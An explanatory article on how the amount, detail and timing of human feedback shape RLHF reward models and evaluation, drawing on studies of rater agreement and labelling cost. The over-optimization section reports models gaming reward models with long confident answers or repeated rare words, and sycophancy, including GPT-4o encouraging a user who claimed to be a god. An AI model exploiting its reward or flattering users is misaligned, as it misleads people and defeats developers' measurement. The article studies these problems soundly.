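# How the frequency and detail of human feedback affect the training and evaluation of AI models

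## Human feedback and how it reaches a model

In machine learning, human feedback is a person's judgment of a model's output. In training, developers use these judgments to adjust the model so that it produces more of what people judged to be good. In evaluation, they use them to measure the model without changing it, for instance by counting how often people prefer its answers to another model's. A judgment can be as brief as a click on a thumbs-up button or as detailed as a page of written criticism. Developers who pay for judgments must decide how many to buy, how much detail to ask for and how often to collect more.

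### One answer, five kinds of judgment

Someone asks a language model for the three most common gases in Earth's atmosphere and the share of each. The model produces the following text, a variation on an example that Wu, Hu and colleagues used in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023):

Earth's gravity holds the atmosphere in place. Dry air is about 78 percent nitrogen and 21 percent oxygen, and the third most common gas is carbon dioxide.

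The last sentence is false because argon comes third, at a little under 1 percent. The opening sentence is true but irrelevant. The answer also omits the third gas's share. Call this answer A, and suppose the model also produced answer B, which reads in full "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon."

| Form of feedback | What the rater records | What stays unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | B is better than A | Why, and by how much; that B gives no percentages at all |
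| Rating | A gets 3 out of 5 | Which faults cost the two points |
| Error marking | Sentence 1: irrelevant. Sentence 4: false. Whole answer: incomplete | The true fact, and how much each fault matters |
| Critique | "Argon is third, not carbon dioxide. Give its share, and drop the remark about gravity." | Any number that a training algorithm could use directly |
| Correction | "Dry air is about 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and 0.9 percent argon." | The reason for each change, and which change mattered most |

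Light feedback is a quick verdict on a whole output, such as a comparison, a rating, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat application. Detailed feedback includes error marking, critiques and corrections, in which the rater points out a fault, explains it or fixes it. When a model solves a problem in steps, as in mathematics, raters can also judge individual steps, and these judgments are called step labels.

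When people compare two answers, the one they prefer is often not correct, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is only better than the alternative, and both may be false. A rating places each answer on a scale, but people find scales hard to use on open-ended tasks. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespearean style, where picking the better of two is easier than awarding points. Developers also cannot treat ratings and comparisons as interchangeable. When Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both for the same pairs of answers, the two disagreed nearly 60 percent of the time, mostly because one gave a tie and the other picked a winner.

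Omissions are hard to mark as errors because there are no words to underline. Wu and colleagues let their workers apply the label "incomplete" only to a whole answer, and asked them to mark the sentences in the source passages that held the missing information. In the same sitting, the workers also rewrote each answer to fix what they had marked. A correction like this also contains a comparison. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as the original output plus a change, and a rater who makes the change presumably thinks the result is better than the original.

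Detail that a rater supplies does not always reach the model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation step between what a person does at the interface and what a training algorithm can use. Its simplest example for a written remark is a sentiment classifier that turns the text into −1, 0 or +1. Given the critique in the table, the classifier would probably return −1, and the word "argon" would be lost. Light feedback can lose detail too. Anthropic's early work asked raters to rate the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale but, by Lambert's account, reduced the result to a win or loss before training.

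Authors use terms differently, and "critique" is the most likely to mislead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses it for any direct judgment of a single behaviour, often just "good" or "bad", while papers on language models mostly use it to mean a written explanation.

### How many, how detailed, how often

"More feedback" can mean more judgments, more detail in each judgment, or more feedback rounds. In each round, developers sample outputs from the current model, collect judgments of them and update the model. A developer can buy 10,000 comparisons before training starts, or 1,000 in each of ten rounds. Both plans provide the same number of judgments and the same detail, but with ten rounds, most of the judgments are of answers from updated versions of the model, including mistakes it did not make at the start. Spending the same money on a few hundred answers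 with their errors marked would provide fewer but more detailed judgments, which could be collected in one round or several.

A rater who marks the errors in answer A also implicitly reviews all four of its sentences and clears two of them. One paper might count this as one annotated answer and another as at least four sentence-level verdicts, so a claim that two methods received "the same amount of feedback" means little unless the unit is clear (answers, labels or minutes of work). Data collection and training can also run on different schedules. For Meta's Llama 2, Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection and five steps of reinforcement learning.

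Who chooses the outputs to be judged also matters. Developers choose which outputs paid raters see, while users decide for themselves when to click a thumbs-up button. Metz and colleagues note that people who rarely give this kind of feedback probably do so when an answer was very good or very bad. Even ten thousand such clicks are therefore a poor sample of the model's ordinary answers, and the absence of a click may indicate approval or nothing at all.

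### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. Researchers call the system in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged it prohibitively expensive to have people supply every reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead asked people about less than 1 percent of what the system did, and trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict what people would have said about the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

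Developers usually begin with a language model that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. They use it to generate two or more answers to each of a set of prompts. Its word selection is partly random, so the atmosphere question can yield both A and B.

Raters then compare the answers and pick a winner or, in many interfaces, declare a tie. Developers handle ties differently. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and threw out pairs that the rater could not compare, whereas Bansal and colleagues threw out ties too.

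Next, developers fit the reward model. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Nobody supplies the right number for any answer. The only data are choices between pairs, and the link between the choices and the numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

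Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 2, then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) is about 7.39. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is therefore 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 27 percent, and the chance for B is 73 percent. Scores of 11 and 12 would give the same prediction. Lambert explains that only the difference between scores matters, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

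Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probabilities to the choices raters made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave B a probability of 73 percent, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose B and 1.31 when the rater chose A. In the second case, the training algorithm makes a larger adjustment, raising A's score relative to B's. To allow for rater mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 percent. Feedback given as ratings does not require pairs. Bansal and colleagues rescaled scores from 1 to 7 onto a range from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict them directly.

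A rater may have preferred B to A because B is accurate about argon, because it leaves out gravity, or because it is much shorter. Even if the rater cared only about argon, a single comparison can't show that. The fitted reward model will depend on whatever features best predict the choices across the whole dataset. If shorter answers happened to win most of the time, it would score short answers highly whether or not anyone valued brevity.

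In the last stage, which involves no people, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard set-up, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the reward model gives a single score at the end of each answer. The true sentence about nitrogen and the false one about carbon dioxide therefore get the same score, and the algorithm needs many samples to determine which sentence was responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem, and much of the argument for detailed feedback is based on it.

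Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. Bansal and colleagues had their model produce 64 answers to each instruction and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

### Over-optimization

The reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy trained hard to raise its score will exploit the errors in that estimate. Over-optimization is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality people care about falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward doesn't accurately measure the quality people care about. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and policies that repeat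 rare words because of a quirk in the reward model.

Measuring reward model overoptimization takes many judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used its labels to train a second, proxy reward model, then optimized against the proxy and tracked the gold score. The relation between the amount of optimization and the gold score followed one mathematical form for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling. In both cases, it changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. These curves describe a simulated rater, which is more consistent than people are.

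In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, Anthropic researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer carried over to the other's. The test probably understates the problem, because any bias the raters shared would be in both halves, and comparing the two reward models wouldn't reveal it.

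Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. After an update in April 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers and too little to accurate ones can reinforce such behaviour.

The usual safeguard is a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The policy then maximizes

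average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. In practice developers often charge the penalty token by token, a token being a word or part of one. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives it 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1, and with β at 0.1 the policy loses 0.11 of reward for using it. The price is the same whether the new word is an improvement or a trick, so the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model without repairing it. Lambert adds that a higher penalty can mean more training steps, and he regards over-optimization as something RLHF can never fully get rid of. Fresh judgments attack the cause more directly: Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons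 during training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

### Agreement between raters

Two raters who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. Inter-annotator agreement measures how closely their judgments match. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but two people choosing between A and B by coin toss would match half the time. Chance-corrected statistics account for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. If two raters match on 75 percent of pairs where chance would give 50, kappa is 0.5; a value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Accounting for chance can change how a result looks. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7 percent agreement between one rater and the consensus of three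 others, on a choice between A, B and "equal", with half credit when only one side said "equal". Choosing among the three options at random would give about 56 percent under that rule. Kappa can also be low when raters agree on most items, which matters for error marking because most sentences have no errors. If both raters mark 95 percent of sentences as error-free, chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so raters who match on 94 percent of sentences get a kappa of only 0.37.

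### From video clips to current practice

Christiano and colleagues tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors chose between pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per choice, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per experiment. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to written summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to general instructions in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Lambert, that work used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage.

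That single pipeline no longer describes how developers train leading models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes. By 2024, open recipes had often replaced the reward model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, and had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek built the training of its R1 model around large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. Developers still use preference judgments where no program can check the answer. R1's final training stage, for example, combined preference-based reward models with checkable problems.

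Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many newer teams use another model's judgments instead of human ratings.

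## How consistently people judge at different levels of detail

A rater who scores a whole answer has to weigh its true sentences against its false ones, and two careful raters can weigh them differently. A rater who judges a single sentence has less to weigh. Detailed feedback ought therefore to be more consistent than light feedback, and for factual errors it often is. For some other faults, raters who look more closely agree less. (Agreement isn't accuracy in any case. Raters who share a blind spot, or who fall for the same persuasive answer, will agree on the wrong verdict.)

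### Medical answers, whole and by the sentence

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate the same answers at both levels of detail. They took 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app and paired each with three answers, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They hired six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care experience through a freelancing site, and three of the six judged each of the 300 pairs. Each physician rated every assigned answer twice, once as a whole and once by rating up to six randomly chosen sentences from it. The two formats alternated in blocks so that neither always came first.

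The physicians rated three qualities on a five-point scale: whether the answer fit current medical knowledge (correctness), whether it addressed the patient's question (relevance), and whether it communicated risks. Bologna and colleagues merged the five points into three before calculating agreement. They also tried a second method for the sentence ratings, converting them into a yes or no for the whole answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence was relevant.

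| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on sentences (two scoring methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

These figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which treats every option as equally likely by chance, so with three options it sets chance agreement at one third, however often raters actually use each one. This matters when almost every item gets the same verdict, as in the sentence format here, where average correctness scores ran from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1. If two raters each called a random 97 percent of sentences correct, they would agree on about 94 percent and have a Randolph's kappa of 0.91 without any ability to spot errors. Part of the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 may therefore reflect how few sentences looked wrong. The same effect may explain part of the fall for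 relevance, where lower sentence scores left more room for disagreement.

Still, there is a good reason for correctness and relevance to behave differently. When one patient asked what causes ringworm, the physician named fungi as the cause, then described the rash, how it spreads and how to treat it. A rater can check the sentence about fungi against medical knowledge and ignore the rest. Raters might disagree about whether the sentence on treatment is relevant. One might call it padding because the patient didn't ask, and another might think that anyone with ringworm wants to know. Shown the whole reply, both would probably agree that it answers the question. Bologna and colleagues give much the same explanation, that a fact is found in one place while relevance depends on several pieces of text together.

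Omissions are even harder to judge because the rater has to decide what the answer should have contained. Agreement on risks was low in both formats, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try giving raters a checklist of risks. They also concede that sentence-level judgment can miss errors that span sentences, such as problems with dosages.

The level of detail affected how the answers ranked as well as how much raters agreed. When raters judged whole answers, those written by physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, below GPT-4's (0.92) and Llama's (0.93). When raters judged individual sentences, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, the highest of the three. The physicians' answers were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who see a whole answer mistake length for substance. If so, the whole-answer raters gave the physicians lower correctness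 scores because their answers were short.

The physicians spent an average of 239 seconds on an answer when they rated it whole and 460 seconds when they rated its sentences. In a survey afterwards, on seven-point scales, they reported that rating sentences was more mentally demanding than rating whole answers (4.5 against 4.0) and took more effort (4.83 against 4.0). But they also felt slightly more successful at it (6.33 against 6.0), less rushed (3.5 against 3.83) and less frustrated (1.5 against 2.5). With only six respondents, the small differences mean little. One physician found sentence rating more demanding but thought it had more depth. Another found it tricky because the highlighted sentence still had to be read in context.

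To see whether rating could take less time, Bologna and colleagues recalculated the scores from three sentences per answer. These correlated above 0.8 with the scores from all six, but because the three sentences are half of the six, the correlation would be about 0.7 even if the sentences in an answer were unrelated. The three-sentence scores varied less between raters than whole-answer scores did for correctness and risks, though slightly more for relevance. Rating three sentences might take half of the 460 seconds needed for six, or 230 seconds, which is about as long as one whole-answer rating. However, no physician actually rated only three, and the time might fall by less than half because they would still have to read the question and the whole answer.

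At the end of the study, each physician judged six of the earliest pairs again. On correctness, they repeated their own verdict 97 percent of the time when rating whole answers and 86 percent when rating sentences. On relevance, they did so 86 percent of the time for whole answers and 64 percent for sentences. They were more consistent with sentences only on risks, at 67 percent compared with 47 percent for whole answers. Six pairs are too few to settle anything, but the result for correctness is the opposite of the one for agreement between physicians, which was higher when they rated sentences.

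### Factual errors in summaries

If detailed judgment suits local facts, it should work well for checking whether a source document supports the claims in a summary. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LONGEVAL* on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. They had first surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, 73 percent of which reported no human evaluation of the summaries. Of the 44 papers that did, 37 asked raters to judge the summary as a whole.

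One study compared two sets of judgments of the same 120 summaries. In one set, three raters gave each summary a single score. In the other, three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 for the single scores and 7.8 for the clause-based scores.

Some of that improvement comes from averaging. A rater who misjudges one clause out of 20 moves the score by 5 points, while one who is a step off on a five-point scale moves it by at least 20. The gap was widest for the stories (18.5 against 6.8), but there Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary scores that an earlier team had collected from its own raters, so the raters differed as well as the format. For the biomedical summaries, the spread fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and when the researchers stopped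 the models from copying long phrases out of the source, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3. Both formats ranked the summarization systems in the same order, but clause judgments gave narrower margins of error from the same number of summaries.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether raters could skip some of the clauses. Scores based on a random half of the clauses had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores based on all of them, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30 to 40 percent. When raters judged 30 percent of the clauses or less, their scores for the biomedical texts became less consistent than whole-summary ratings.

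Judging only some of a summary's clauses saves less time than it seems to, because much of the work comes before the first judgment. The stories were about 5,000 words each. In a separate test with planted errors, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds per clause overall. Software that highlighted source passages likely to support each clause sped up the first few judgments but didn't save time overall, and accuracy was about the same with the highlights (92 percent) as without them (93 percent).

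Agreement on factual labels was much lower in other datasets. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) lists the agreement that earlier teams reported for sentence-level labels in summaries. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 between pairs of students, 0.42 and 0.34 between linguists on two sets of dialogues, 0.17 between lawyers on legislation and 0.11 between doctors on medical papers. The paper concludes that human evaluation becomes unreliable at this level of detail.

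Their list contains no whole-summary judgments, so it can't show that detail lowered the agreement. It also isn't directly comparable with the figures from *CQA-EVAL*. The two imaginary raters who each called a random 97 percent of sentences correct had a Randolph's kappa of 0.91, but their Cohen's kappa would be about 0. Cohen's kappa falls when errors are rare, as they were in the legal and medical summaries. After Oh and colleagues discarded sentences on which the two experts disagreed, their training set from this source held 421 sentences labelled correct and 19 labelled wrong. The low values are still a problem for anyone who wants detailed feedback, because raters can agree on nearly every sentence when nearly all are correct, and still disagree about where the errors are.

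### Error marking in translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a very detailed scheme for evaluating translations. Trained experts mark each faulty stretch of text, assign it a category such as terminology or style, and grade it as minor or major. A common formula then subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simpler scheme, ESA, in which raters mark errors and grade their severity but skip the category. With the marks still in view, they then score the passage from 0 to 100.

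The researchers tested both schemes on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Ten MQM professionals used the full scheme, and two other groups, eight bilingual speakers and ten translators, used ESA. The rankings from each scheme matched those of an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign for 94.9 percent of the pairs of translation sources. The median time per passage, averaged across raters, was 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM, which Kocmi and colleagues report as a 32 percent saving. When all the raters are pooled, the times are 29 and 38 seconds, a saving of 23 percent. The saving in money was larger, because the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage.

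The table shows how closely two groups' scores matched, and how closely each rater's scores matched their own two months later. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

| Comparison | Measure | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups | Pearson (size of scores) | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Between groups | Kendall (order of scores) | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Same rater, two months later | Pearson | 0.403 | 0.189 |
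| Same rater, two months later | Kendall | 0.149 | 0.207 |

ESA scores higher in the between-group rows, but the conditions weren't equal. Both ESA groups worked in the same interface. The MQM professionals were compared with raters from the earlier campaign, who used a different interface, saw the documents in a different order and marked about 3.4 errors per passage, while the professionals marked about 0.5. The repeat test is fairer, but its two measures disagree. Kocmi and colleagues write that ESA scored higher throughout, but in their figures MQM scored higher on one of these measures. The safest conclusion is that dropping the error categories saved time without an obvious loss of consistency.

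MQM raters did not apply the categories very consistently. When they returned after two months, only 29 percent of their error marks overlapped between the two sessions, and 12 percent overlapped with the same severity and category.

ESA was less reliable than MQM for locating errors. As an attention check, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for MQM, but they marked the damaged words only 56 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent. Many ESA raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking the words. That is harmless when the aim is to rank translation systems, but a training method that learns from marked words would miss those errors.

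In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the difference between the errors trained people mark comes from oversight. They gave professional translators a translation that already carried MQM marks and asked them to correct the marks, without telling them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. When reviewing their own earlier marks, the translators kept more than 80 percent unchanged. They also added new ones, equal to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for English to German.

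This second pass made separate raters agree more often. Riley and colleagues measured how often two sets of marks led to the same verdict on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. When both sets had been through a second pass, the rate rose from 57 to 66 percent for English to German and from 53 to 57 percent for Chinese to English. No rater worked on both sets, so they weren't simply copying one another. Some of the disagreement in detailed feedback therefore comes from people who would agree on the errors but happened to miss different ones.

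A reviewer can also keep the first rater's mistakes. Riley and colleagues planted false error marks in one document per language pair, and translators left 13 percent of them in place for Chinese to English and 25 percent for English to German. One translator kept 79 percent. A second human pass also takes labour that could go to another independent rater. Starting from automatic marks avoids that extra labour. When a language model (GPT-4 or a specially trained Gemini) replaced the first human rater, the translators worked 12 percent faster than from scratch in one language pair and 2 percent faster in the other. Their marks also agreed better with the human-reviewed ones in almost every comparison.

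### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Verdicts also depend on the form of light feedback. Bansal and colleagues had 26 crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of answers. Half rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the other half compared the answers in each pair. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the verdicts of three. The ratings and comparisons conflicted for almost 60 percent of pairs.

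In 45 percent of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both formats produced a winner in only 41.5 percent of pairs, and in about a third of those (14 percent of all pairs), the winners were opposite. The two formats gave the same result on 40.6 percent of pairs, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had been unrelated but had produced wins and ties at the same rates. This gives a kappa of about 0.11.

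Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between raters, because different people did the rating and the comparing. But people also tend to judge differently in the two formats. Raters placed about 80 percent of the answers above the midpoint of the scale, which makes equal scores likely, while a person who has to compare two good answers will look for a difference. Conflicts were also more common when the answers were close in quality, where the verdict can depend on which qualities a person values. In one pair, the people comparing preferred the denser answer and found the other dull, while the people rating marked the denser answer down for being dense.

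The feedback format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model on 553 instructions. When people compared answers, Alpaca alone won 33.9 percent of the time, Alpaca with the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2 percent, and Alpaca with the comparison-trained one won 45.1 percent. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained reward model did better, improving on Alpaca alone by 5 points, while the comparison-trained one improved on it by 4.3.

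That last difference is about four instructions out of 553, so it is closer to a tie than a reversal. The effect on the size of the improvement is larger. A developer who used comparisons for both training and evaluation would report a gain of 11.2 points, more than twice the gain measured by rating the same model.

### Workload and fatigue

Even very light work can tire raters. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onward, mainly for two of the three people, and kappa fell most steeply in the same batches. The researchers interpret the long runs as labelling without paying attention.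 With only three people, the evidence is suggestive at best, and a batch with more texts of one sentiment would also produce longer runs.

Judging long outputs takes much more work. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each read 60 pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The median across all their judgments was 5.2 minutes per pair. At that pace, 60 pairs take more than five hours. Individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish a pair in 108 seconds, a rater would have to read about 500 words a minute and would have no time left for scoring. The researchers kept the fastest rater's data because this person was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because excluding the data did not distort the overall result. The second reason is stronger, since a rater who skims every pair also keeps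 a steady pace.

Raters commonly speed up as they work. In the translation study by Kocmi and colleagues, they became about 0.2 seconds faster with each passage under both schemes, which the researchers attributed to learning. Timing alone doesn't show whether raters are getting more practiced or paying less attention. Researchers could test this by planting errors and comparing how many the raters catch early and late in a session.

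The physicians in *CQA-EVAL* were paid by the hour and had flexible deadlines, and Krishna and colleagues paid raters for the time they took. The agreement in both studies therefore comes from people with little reason to rush. Raters paid by the item have a reason to stop looking early, and small errors are the easiest to skip. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that raters using MQM, the more complicated scheme, skipped minor errors to save time even though they weren't paid by the item.

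## What a judgment tells a model and what it costs

Raters make mistakes whether they judge whole answers or single sentences. A developer can pay for more judgments to average out the mistakes, or for judgments that each contain more information. Information theory gives a rough way to compare the two options by measuring how much each judgment reduces uncertainty, though some experimental results contradict this measure.

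### How much a comparison can tell

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison asks one such question (is A better than B?), so it carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if the rater is never wrong. If the rater picks the better answer with probability p, a comparison carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

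H is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the vote. For a rater who is right 75 percent of the time, the two terms of H are 0.31 and 0.50, so H is 0.81 and the comparison provides 0.19 bits. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits. At 50 percent, the vote is random and provides no information. When the choice is a matter of taste, "right" has to mean voting as most of the intended users would.

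By this count, a comparison from the 90 percent rater is worth about 2.8 comparisons from the 75 percent rater, so a developer who pays ten times as much for it is overpaying.

The formula assumes that either answer was equally likely to be the better one. Suppose a developer pairs a strong model with a weak one, and the strong model's answer is better 90 percent of the time. A vote from the rater who is right 75 percent of the time then carries only 0.07 bits, because the better answer was already easy to guess. It is harder to guess when the answers are closely matched, but raters make more mistakes on those pairs.

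### Three votes on one pair, or one vote on each of three

Suppose a developer can afford three judgments from raters who are each right 75 percent of the time. If all three raters judge the same pair, there is a 42.2 percent chance that all of them are right and another 42.2 percent chance that exactly two are. The majority is therefore right 84.4 percent of the time, which provides 0.37 bits of information. If each rater judges a different pair, the three judgments provide 3 × 0.19, or about 0.57 bits.

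Some of the loss comes from discarding the vote count. A unanimous verdict is right 96 percent of the time, but a 2–1 verdict is right only 75 percent of the time, the same as a single vote, because two opposing votes cancel out. Recording the split keeps 0.45 bits per pair. Throwing out every 2–1 pair makes the remaining labels much more accurate but yields only 0.34 bits per pair paid for.

These calculations assume that raters err independently. If all three raters prefer long answers, the majority vote will be biased toward them too, and the second and third votes will add less information than calculated. Spreading the votes over more pairs doesn't remove a shared bias either.

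Developers still have reasons to repeat labels in training data. They may have few suitable prompts, or they may want to find and remove the pairs on which people really disagree. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) removed such pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (first much better) to 3 (second much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair and averaged them. They then dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three verdicts differed by more than two points, and the 22 percent whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 of what must have been roughly 10,000 pairs.

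Agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Most of that rise comes from the procedure itself, because keeping the most similar verdicts and dropping the disputed pairs raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

### Which bits a model can use

Detailed feedback can carry more than one bit, but often less than the number of marks suggests. If a rater marks each of four sentences as right or wrong, the marks could carry four bits. But if only 5 percent of sentences are wrong, most marks confirm what the developer would have assumed. Each mark then carries at most 0.29 bits, and the four together about 1.1, even from a perfect rater.

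The information in feedback also has to be relevant to what the model should learn, and the training method has to be able to use it. A comparison is wasted if it only teaches the reward model to score short answers higher. The detail in a critique is also lost when software reduces it to a single score.

When a developer turns a correction into a comparison, the corrected version always ranks above the original, so the ranking carries no information. Everything the rater contributed is in the corrected text.

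Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, studied the value of richer labels for images. A hard label names one class, such as "dog". A soft label gives every class a probability: most likely a dog, but possibly a wolf. To compare them, the researchers counted how many statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z" each kind of label implies, since each such statement is worth at most one bit. For n images and k classes, the totals are

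hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

With ten images and ten classes, hard labels settle 180 of the 3,420 possible statements and soft labels settle 900. The researchers assumed that a soft label costs k times as much as a hard one, so in this example the developer gets five times the information for ten times the price. In their simulations, soft labels were at least as good a purchase when there were few images or few classes, and hard labels became the better buy as both numbers grew and money was tight. (They discount for rater error more gently than 1 − H(p) does, by multiplying the count by the share of correct responses. Under their rule, coin-toss responses would keep half their value.)

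They then trained image classifiers on labels from real people. With eight images per class, hard labels gave an error score of 2.20 and the best soft labels from people gave 2.12, where lower is better. With 80 images per class, the scores were 1.80 and 1.67. As a control, the researchers softened the hard labels by formula, giving every other class the same small probability. These labels needed no additional human input and scored 2.13 and 1.71. Most of the improvement on these small datasets therefore came from making the labels less absolute, and little of it came from what people knew about classes such as dogs and wolves. Soft labels had a growing advantage over hard ones on images that differed strongly from the training data.

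More detail did not always improve performance, which generally rose as labels became softer and then fell again. For most purposes, labels covering only the most likely classes did better than labels that scored all ten. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, a 2025 paper, gives a theoretical reason why a partial label can be enough. It concludes that the extra supervision need only cover the classes the rater did not choose. In feedback on text, the equivalent would be to skip the parts of a critique that restate the verdict.

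### Ratings, comparisons and reasons for the same answers

Studies that use different feedback formats usually also use different prompts and raters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the format. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having raters score two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compare the answers and write a justification for their choice.

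Ratings and comparisons matched closely in Wang and colleagues' data, where the strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that the two formats conflicted for most pairs. At least part of this difference comes from the study design, because Wang and colleagues had the same people use both formats in one sitting, so the scores they had just given could shape the comparison. Comparisons still added information when two answers had the same helpfulness score, because raters showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

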